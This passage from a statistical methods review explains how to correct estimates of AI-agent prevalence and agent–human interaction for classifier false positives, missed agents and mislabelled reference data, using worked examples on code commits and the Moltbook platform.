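If F in the worked example were 9%, the formula would give −0.4%. An estimate falls below zero whenever the method flags a share of actors smaller than the false positive rate. This can happen by chance when agents are rare, or because F is lower in the field than in the validation data.

Many researchers replace a negative estimate with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does in a study of how often reviews of the same paper make similar points. This is reasonable for a single result, but it raises an average over many sites because it removes the errors that push estimates below zero and keeps those that push them up. It is better to average the raw values and report the interval.

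The interval has to include the uncertainty in T and F as well as in q. For a large sample, the standard error of the estimate is roughly:

SE(p) = √(SE(q)² + (1 − p)² SE(F)² + p² SE(T)²) / (T − F)

Suppose a researcher applies the commit classifier to 100,000 commits, after measuring T on 500 commits by agents and F on 2,000 by people. If the rates are as above, the estimate is 5.9%, with a 95% interval from about 3.5% to 8.3%. Treating T and F as exact would give an interval from 5.5% to 6.3%, which is far too narrow. About nine tenths of the variance comes from F, so the researcher should put most of any further labelling effort into commits by people. Running the classifier on another million commits would barely narrow the interval.

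The formula assumes that commits are independent, but those in the same repository tend to be alike. A common solution is to simulate the whole process. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* runs 10,000 simulations. Each one draws a new set of papers from the original 82, draws new values of T and F from the ranges that the validation sample allows, and applies the correction. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

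Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, found that the choice of search keywords could add uncertainty beyond sampling error and widen the interval. The same could happen in a study that finds posts by searching for words such as "agent".

### Corrected counts of AI-written text

None of the studies of AI agents discussed so far corrects its count this way, but some recent studies of AI-written text do. Their results show that the correction depends heavily on whether the error rates measured in the validation data also hold in the field.

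The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), analysed 5.1 million web pages from 71 snapshots of the public web between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with an interval from 22.9% to 24.4%.

The main detector's threshold was set to give a 1% false positive rate on benchmark texts. On web pages from before 2022, when AI-written text was rare, the detector flagged 4.5% of pages in English and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Almost all of these flags were mistakes. A commercial detector flagged only two of 20,100 pre-2022 pages, and neither was among the 1,593 that the main detector had flagged. A researcher who took the false positive rate from the benchmark would have greatly overestimated the amount of AI-written text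 on bilingual pages.

Visokay and colleagues let the error rates differ by language, length and type of site, and included the uncertainty in those rates in the interval around their final estimate. They also excluded benchmark texts from the main detector's training data. Including them would have raised the detector's apparent true positive rate (T) for fully AI-written English text from about 73% to 90% and made the prevalence estimate about 20% too low.

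The interval for bilingual pages, 19.3% to 21.0%, still looks too narrow. With one detector and a T of about 73%, each percentage point of error in F would shift the estimate by almost two points. The full model uses a second detector and allows error rates to change after 2021, which should help. But false positives clustered on particular websites, perhaps because of page templates, so F could change when those websites change their templates.

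Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, corrected a count of AI-written computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv. Their method estimates the AI-written share of a whole group of papers without labelling each one. For papers from 2020 to 2022, the estimates were 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for others, and they used these values as F. After correction, the shares for later papers were 21.4% for review papers and 14.0% for others.

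The correction assumed that the method misses almost nothing. On that assumption, the uncorrected shares would have been about 32% and 16%, so the correction cut the gap between the two kinds of paper from 16 percentage points to 7. If T, the share of true cases that the method detects, were 80%, the corrected share for review papers would be about 28% instead of 21%. Even after correction for false positives, the method disagreed with a commercial detector that had flagged no papers from before 2023. For review papers in 2025, the detector gave 43% and the corrected method gave 28%.

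The false positive rate, F, can also change with which labels count as positive. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors on essays from before ChatGPT. One had a very low false positive rate when only "AI" labels counted as positive, but the rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and less confident labels also counted.

### More agents, or agents that look different?

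Researchers who follow a platform over time usually label a sample once and apply the same correction to later months. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) divides this work into two steps. In calibration, researchers label a sample and work out how scores relate to true labels. In extrapolation, they assume that part of this relationship still holds in the new data. Two such assumptions are common, and they can lead to very different estimates.

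The standard correction assumes fixed error rates, meaning that agents and people each keep getting the same range of scores as before and only the mix of the two changes. This assumption suits a platform where more operators start to run the same agents in the same way.

If the calibration curve is fixed, the share of agents at each score stays the same, while the number of actors with each score can change. To estimate the number of agents, the researcher multiplies the number of actors at each score by the share of agents at that score and adds up the results. This method could suit a project whose developers always give large routine changes to an agent. A month with more of these changes will have more high scores, but a commit with a given score will be as likely as before to come from an agent.

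Suppose the share of commits that the classifier flags doubles from 8.83% to 17.66%. Assuming fixed error rates gives an estimated prevalence of 26%. Assuming a fixed calibration curve gives only 8.5%, because agents made 33.2% of the flagged commits and 3.3% of the others in the original data. The calibration method can't give an estimate above 33.2% or below 3.3%, however many of the commits agents actually made.

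Wu and Resnick simulated both situations with a strong and a weak classifier. The method for fixed error rates used the whole distribution of scores instead of a single threshold.

| What stayed the same in the simulation | Classifier | True share | Estimate with fixed error rates | Estimate with fixed calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within each group | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
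| Scores within each group | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Share of positives at each score | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Share of positives at each score | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier gave an accurate estimate with the right assumption, but it was off by 36 or 65 percentage points with the wrong one. The strong classifier was off by less than 8 points with the wrong assumption. The commit classifier is weak, so the choice of assumption matters a great deal.

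A change in how agents look is harder to handle. Suppose prevalence stays at 5.9%, but a new version of an agent writes shorter commit messages and T falls from 49.7% to 25%. The flagged share drops to 7.4%, and the standard correction gives a prevalence of 2.5%. The calibration curve gives 5.5%, which is much closer, but mainly because it responds so little to any change. It would also have missed most of a real fall in prevalence. Neither method's assumption holds here, and the only good solution is to label new commits.

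Researchers can compare the two estimates to see how much the assumption matters. It matters little if they are close. If they are far apart, a small set of fresh labels from the new month will probably help more than any adjustment to the old labels.

### Combining hand labels with machine labels

If researchers can label a random sample from the platform itself, they don't need to borrow T and F from elsewhere. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses such a sample to correct the machine labels directly. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula, which for a count of agents becomes:

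p = λ × (flagged share of the unlabelled actors) + average of (true label − λ × machine label) in the hand-labelled sample

Labels are 1 for an agent and 0 for anyone else. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the estimate relies on the classifier. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the hand labels, and at λ = 1 it is the share the classifier flags as agents plus the average of the hand label minus the classifier's label in the hand-labelled sample. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the classifier is badly biased.

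Suppose a researcher hand-labels 1,000 random commits and finds that agents made 59 of them. The classifier flagged 88 of the 1,000, so it overstated the agents' share by 2.9 percentage points. It flagged 8.83% of the other commits, and subtracting 2.9 points gives a corrected share of 5.9%.

A poor classifier adds little to the hand labels. The estimate from the 1,000 hand labels alone has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Giving the commit classifier full weight (λ = 1) would increase the margin to 1.8 points, because the classifier makes many mistakes. The best weight, about 0.3, reduces it to 1.4, about as much as adding 150 hand labels would. A classifier that caught 95% of agents and wrongly flagged 0.5% of people would reduce the margin to about 0.5 points.

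Newer versions can do more with the same number of labels. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) describes one that is more likely to pick a case for hand-labelling when the classifier is unsure of it. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) explains another, design-based supervised learning, which corrects later statistical analyses that use the machine labels. All of them need true labels for cases chosen with known probabilities, and researchers who study agents often can't get such labels.

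### When the reference labels are wrong

The "human" commits in Horikawa and colleagues' data almost certainly include some by unsigned agents. When the classifier correctly flags one of these, the test counts a false positive. If u is the share of hidden agents in the "human" group and the classifier catches them as often as other agents, then:

apparent F = (1 − u) × true F + u × T

Suppose hidden agents made 5% of the "human" commits, in line with Ghaleb's figure for pull requests. The classifier's false positive rate would then be about 4.0% instead of the apparent 6.27%, and its precision would be higher than it seemed. With the lower false positive rate, the standard correction gives a prevalence of 10.6% instead of 5.9%.

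The "agent" labels can be wrong too, for instance when a signed commit is mostly a person's work. Horikawa and colleagues therefore say the direction of the bias in their performance figures is unknown.

Measuring F on commits from before agents existed would keep hidden agents out of the sample. But older human commits are easier to distinguish from agents' commits than current human commits are, so this would probably underestimate F and overestimate prevalence.

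A method by Egami and Shin (2026), cited in *Counting Under Disagreement*, can also estimate error rates without any true labels by comparing three or more classifiers. The classifiers must make their mistakes independently, which is a hard condition to meet. Visokay and colleagues found that two detectors from the same company often missed the same AI-written texts, so they left one detector out of their model.

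### When to report a range

When u is unknown, a single corrected number overstates how precisely prevalence is known. In the commit data, the lowest possible value of the true F is zero. In that case, every flagged "human" commit would be by a hidden agent, and prevalence would be 8.83 / 49.7, or 17.8%. If there were no hidden agents, prevalence would be 5.9%. The data therefore support a range from 5.9% to 17.8%, assuming that the signatures are genuine and that unsigned agents are as easy to detect as signed ones.

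The upper end depends heavily on that last assumption. If the classifier caught unsigned agents only half as often, prevalence could be as high as 30%. If it flagged them no more often than it flagged people, the classifier would give no upper limit.

*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) recommends that researchers state a plausible range for a test's accuracy and work out which infection rates fit the results. This is useful in epidemics, where they may know only roughly how many infections a test detects. For the commit classifier, letting T vary from 40% to 60% and F from 4% to 8% gives a prevalence between 1.6% and 13.4%. Unlike a confidence interval, this range would not narrow if more commits were collected, only if the error rates were better known.

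The extremes of such a range may combine values of T and F that could not occur together. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that the possible values of T and F are linked when the uncertainty comes from errors in the reference labels. Ignoring this link makes the range wider than necessary.

A point estimate is defensible when the researchers have reliable labels for a random sample from the same platform and period. If the error rates come from another site, from an earlier version of the agents or from labels that count unsigned agents as people, a range better reflects the uncertainty. A range can still be informative. In the paper on infections, the bounds ruled out some of the bolder guesses about how far COVID-19 had spread in early 2020. Similarly, if its assumptions hold, a range of 5.9% to 17.8% would rule out a claim that agents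 write a third of the commits in these repositories.

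## How do labelling errors distort findings about behaviour and interaction?

A study can correct its estimate of the number of agents and still mislabel many accounts. These errors affect every comparison between agents and people, and they affect studies of how agents treat one another even more, because both accounts in an interaction need the right label.

### Labelling both sides of a pair

Suppose 5% of a platform's actors are agents, the rest are people, and actors pair up at random. Out of 100,000 pairs, about 250 will be two agents, 9,500 will be an agent and a person, and 90,250 will be two people. The labelling method correctly labels 80% of agents (T) and wrongly labels 5% of people as agents (F).

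The method will label about 766 pairs as agent-to-agent, or 0.77% of all pairs, while the true share is 0.25%. Of the 766, only 160 are pairs of agents, 380 are an agent and a wrongly flagged person, and 226 are two wrongly flagged people. Precision is therefore about 21% for pairs, compared with 46% for single actors, because both flags in a pair must be correct (0.46 × 0.46 ≈ 0.21). A researcher who read these 766 exchanges to learn how agents treat one another would mostly be reading exchanges that involved a person.

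The errors can also hide much of a real pattern. Suppose agents seek each other out and form 1,000 pairs, four times as many as chance would produce. The method would label about 1,188 pairs as agent-to-agent, only 1.6 times the 766 expected from random pairing.

### Correcting the counts of pairs

Berry, Sirianni and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier*, extend the single-actor correction to pairs. They start with a table of the chances that each kind of true pair gets each label. In the example, it looks like this:

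| Label | Two agents | Agent and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent–agent | T² = 64% | TF = 4% | F² = 0.25% |
| Mixed | 2T(1 − T) = 32% | T(1 − F) + (1 − T)F = 77% | 2F(1 − F) = 9.5% |
| Human–human | (1 − T)² = 4% | (1 − T)(1 − F) = 19% | (1 − F)² = 90.25% |

Multiplying the true counts by the percentages in a row and adding them up gives the number of pairs with that label. The three rows give 766, 15,969 and 83,266. A researcher knows these observed counts and wants the true ones, so the correction inverts the table, which means solving the same three equations in the other direction. For pairs of agents, the solution is:

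true agent pairs = [(1 − F)² × AA − F(1 − F) × M + F² × HH] / (T − F)²

AA, M and HH are the observed numbers of agent–agent, mixed and human–human pairs. In the example, the formula gives (691.0 − 758.5 + 208.2) / 0.5625, or 250. It doesn't assume that pairs form at random, so it would also recover the 1,000 pairs in the second case.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. If the pairs were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 90 pairs, compared with about 31 if the researcher knew everyone's true status. Berry and colleagues found that this loss of precision sometimes outweighs the reduction in bias. They simulated networks in which a fifth of the actors belonged to a minority that mostly linked to itself. When the classifier mislabelled 20% of each group, it reduced the measured preference for one's own group by about 83%, and the correction removed nearly all of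 that bias. When it mislabelled 30%, the corrected share of links within the minority had a larger typical error than the uncorrected one.

The correction assumes that the researcher knows T and F. In the example, an F of 4% would give an estimate of 391 agent pairs, and an F of 6% would give 138. The rates also have to describe the actors who appear in pairs, and very active accounts appear in many pairs. Suppose the method flags 5% of people overall but 10% of the active people who fill most pairs. A correction that used 5% would give an estimate of about 1,280 agent pairs when there were 250.

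### Errors that two accounts share

The table also assumes that an error on one account doesn't make an error on the other more likely. This assumption fails when accounts share an operator, because two agents with the same harness and instructions look alike, so a method tends to catch both or miss both. Human-run accounts can also be mislabelled together, for example when a company publishes from several accounts through one scheduling program.

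Suppose 2,000 of the 90,250 human pairs are of this kind and the two accounts always get the same label. The method will label 100 of these pairs as agent-to-agent, instead of the five expected if errors were independent. The corrected estimate will rise from 250 agent pairs to about 419. Collecting more data won't help if the new data have the same share of linked accounts.

A classifier can make the same error about many accounts even when different people run them. *Going beyond accuracy* (Berry, Sirianni and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that guesses gender from first names. It may label everyone called Leslie as a woman, although in one community most people with that name are men. The classifier then makes the same mistake about many people who know each other. Similarly, a classifier that treats long commit messages as a sign of an agent could mislabel many members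 of a coding project where everyone writes them.

Standard accuracy scores don't reveal this problem. In simulated networks, Berry and colleagues compared three classifiers with almost the same AUC (0.846 to 0.853), but the bias in the measured preference for one's own group ranged from 0.8% to 17.6%. Much of the reduction in bias came from giving the classifier each actor's number of links as an input. They also recommend drawing a random sample of pairs and finding the true status of both members. This measures the shared errors directly, and it gave more accurate results than labelling a similar number of separate actors.

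### Why differences between groups shrink

Suppose agents on the same platform publish an average of 20 posts a day and people publish 10. Of the 8.75% of actors labelled as agents, 46% are agents and 54% are people, so this group averages 14.6 posts. The actors labelled as people are nearly all people and average 10.1 posts, so the measured gap is 4.5 posts a day instead of the true 10.

The amount of shrinkage depends on precision and on negative predictive value, the share of actors labelled as non-agents who really are non-agents. If the errors are random within each group:

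apparent gap = true gap × (precision + negative predictive value − 1)

In the example, the negative predictive value is 98.9%, so the multiplier is 0.457 + 0.989 − 1, or about 0.45. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) traces this result to a 1973 paper by the economist Dennis Aigner.

The multiplier changes with prevalence even if T and F stay the same. It is 0.14 when 1% of actors are agents and 0.77 when 50% are. A researcher who followed a platform while agents grew from 1% to 5% of its actors would see the measured gap widen from 1.4 posts to 4.5, even if neither agents nor people had changed their behaviour. The same error can arise when comparing two platforms with different shares of agents.

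TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) warn in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* that even random labelling errors can exaggerate an effect in a regression with several factors. Regression is a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. Researchers sometimes reason that labelling errors shrink a gap, so any gap that still appears must be real, but this holds only in simple cases.

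### When errors depend on the outcome

Labelling errors are often not random. A method that relies partly on activity will tend to label busy people as agents and miss quiet agents. The table holds the platform, error rates and true averages constant and varies only which actors are mislabelled.

| Which actors get the wrong label | Average for labelled agents | Average for labelled people | Apparent gap |
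|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents and random people | 14.6 | 10.1 | 4.5 |
| Quiet agents (4 posts a day) and busy people (30) | 27.3 | 8.9 | 18.4 |
| Random agents and quiet people (1 post a day) | 9.7 | 10.6 | −0.9 |

The second case almost doubles the true gap, and the third reverses it. Dividing by 0.45 would make both estimates worse.

Farahat documents such a reversal in real data. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and Farahat compared pay between the two kinds of job. In the group of postings where remote work was most common, remote jobs paid about 5% more according to the employers' own labels, but about 4% less according to the model's. Across all postings, remote jobs paid about 9% more according to the model's labels and about 15% more after correction.

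The usual check would have missed the problem, because about 95% of the postings that the model flagged as remote were remote. But the model missed 55% of remote postings, and those offered about 8% more pay than similar ones it caught. It tended to overlook a single mention of remote work in a long posting, and longer postings were for better-paid jobs. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, about two thirds of the bias disappeared.

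A study of coding agents could easily have the same problem. The commit classifiers that Horikawa and colleagues tested depend heavily on length, so a study that used them to compare review times for agents' and people's work would probably include too few quick, simple agent commits.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues show that labelling errors can also produce a false finding. They used a classifier with 92% accuracy to label toxic comments among 448,000 comments from news sites. They found a small negative relationship between the number of likes and toxicity when they used the classifier's labels, but none when they used human labels.

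### Corrections for comparisons

Researchers have two main ways to correct a comparison, depending on what they know. The first needs only the two error rates, so it suits studies where the only known cases are agents and people from a separate test. Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron (2026), in *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels*, simulate many datasets with both a true label and a mistaken one, generated at the measured rates. They run the regression on each dataset, measure how far the mistaken labels move the result, and subtract that shift from the real estimate. Their theory assumes that errors are rare and almost unrelated to the unexplained part of the outcome. A method with more false flags than correct ones meets the first condition poorly, and Farahat's data violate the second.

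The second approach needs true labels for some of the actors whose behaviour the study measures. TeBlunthuis and colleagues use this sample to model how the machine label depends on the true label, the outcome and the other variables, and they fit that model together with the main regression. In one of their simulations, the labelling errors depended on the outcome and the uncorrected estimate had the wrong sign. Their method recovered the right answer. Multiple imputation, which fills in the unknown true labels many times and pools the results, also recovered it but was less precise.

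They also suggest a simple test. If the outcome helps to predict the machine label for actors whose true label is known, the errors depend on the outcome. The sample has to include unflagged actors. Farahat also recommends hiding the outcome from whoever assigns the true labels. A reader's judgements of remote status followed pay about three times as closely when the salaries were visible as when they were hidden, although the difference could have been due to chance.

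### Findings that the labels create

Suppose a project has 1,000 commits, all by people, and a researcher labels the 100 with the longest messages as agents' work. The researcher will appear to find that agents write long messages, and probably also that they make large changes, which tend to need more explanation, even though the data contains no agents.

The same circularity affects studies with real agents. If a study labels accounts as autonomous because they post at regular intervals, it can't report regular posting as a trait of autonomous agents. Inclusion criteria cause the same problem. Li required at least five posts before classifying an account, so the classified accounts cannot show how active a typical Moltbook agent is. If a study of interaction labels accounts as agents because they reply quickly, its "agents" will inevitably answer each other quickly. If it labels them based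 on contact with known agents, agents will inevitably appear to prefer interacting with each other.

A check on a label can also be circular. Li's shutdown test was circular because the shutdown itself made posting times look irregular. Li's comparison with content was a fairer test because the content scores used no timing information.

The remedy is to label agents using one set of features and measure outcomes using another, and to choose both before looking at the results. A study of websites could identify agents by their encrypted connections and request headers, then examine which pages they visit. A study of code could identify them by bot accounts and commit trailers, then examine how reviewers respond. The separation may still be incomplete, since one harness can determine both how an agent connects and how it moves through a page. A difference between groups would then reflect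 that harness rather than agents in general.

A researcher can also check a finding by applying the labelling method to commits from 2020, before coding agents existed, and repeating the whole analysis. Everyone the method labels as an agent in those data is a person. If these mislabelled people differ from other people in the same way as the supposed agents of 2026 do, the labelling method probably explains at least part of the finding.

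The advice to include an actor's number of links in a classifier is safe in the method of Berry and colleagues, although it may seem to conflict with this separation. In that method, true labels determine how much weight the number of links receives. Without such labels, a researcher who uses links to identify agents and then studies those agents' links assumes part of the answer.

### Reciprocity and clustering

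Network studies describe who interacts with whom. Two common measures are reciprocity, the share of links that the other side returns, and clustering, how often two partners of the same actor also interact with each other. If a study keeps only the accounts it labels as agents, it loses all the links of every agent it misses. With T = 80%, the study keeps 64% of the links between agents and 51% of the groups of three agents who all interact.

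Reciprocity and clustering can stay accurate despite this loss because they are ratios. When an agent is missed, its links disappear in both directions, so random misses leave both measures about the same on average. *Effects of missing data in social networks* reports simulations in which leaving out random actors did not change clustering. Clustering rose when the data left out some of the settings in which actors meet, and fell when some actors did not report their own links. Because these two errors partly cancelled out, fixing only one could make the estimate worse.

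Missing actions cause a different error. If a crawl records a share r of all links at random, then for every link it records, it has only a chance r of also recording the one in return:

apparent reciprocity = true reciprocity × r

Incomplete data may have lowered a prominent estimate of reciprocity on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 18,855 pairs of accounts that had each responded to the other, which gives a reciprocity of 3.3% across about 1.15 million links. They compare this with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Their crawl caught only some of the nested comments, where many return replies would be, although they collected 7,243 busy discussions again in full. For the true figure to be 22%, the crawl would have to have recorded only 15% of return links, so reciprocity is probably low, but the exact figure is uncertain. The 22% also comes from Twitter users following each other back,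 which is a different kind of link from a comment.

Li, whose dataset had far fewer comments, reports that reciprocity on Moltbook was 23 times lower than in human networks. A less complete record would widen this gap even if the agents behaved the same way, though the two studies also covered different periods.

False positives can distort estimates of reciprocity more than misses. In the example with 5% agents, 79% of the pairs labelled agent-to-agent include a person. If 5% of real agent pairs and 30% of all other pairs were reciprocal, the study would report that about 25% of agent pairs were reciprocal.

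*Estimating the sensitivity of centrality measures w.r.t. measurement errors* (2017) adds two errors that matter when one operator has several accounts: splitting one actor into several and merging several actors into one. If an operator receives a message through one account and answers through another, a study that treats each account as a separate actor will record two unreturned links. Wrongly merging two operators' accounts can make unrelated messages look like an exchange.

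### Checks for a study of interaction

- Correct the pair counts with the lowest and highest plausible values of T and F, measured on actors who appear in pairs, and report both results alongside the uncorrected counts.
- Find the true status of both members in a random sample of pairs from each of the three labelled groups. Look for errors that the two members share, and hide the outcome from whoever does the checking.
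- In that sample, compare the agents that the method caught with those it missed, and the people it flagged with those it didn't. If they differ on the outcome, a simple correction for shrinkage will be wrong.
- Repeat the analysis without pairs that may share an operator, and again without the most active accounts.
- Repeat it with labels from a different kind of evidence, and on data from before agents existed.
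- Delete a further 20% of the labelled agents at random, then separately delete 20% of the links, and see how far reciprocity and clustering move.
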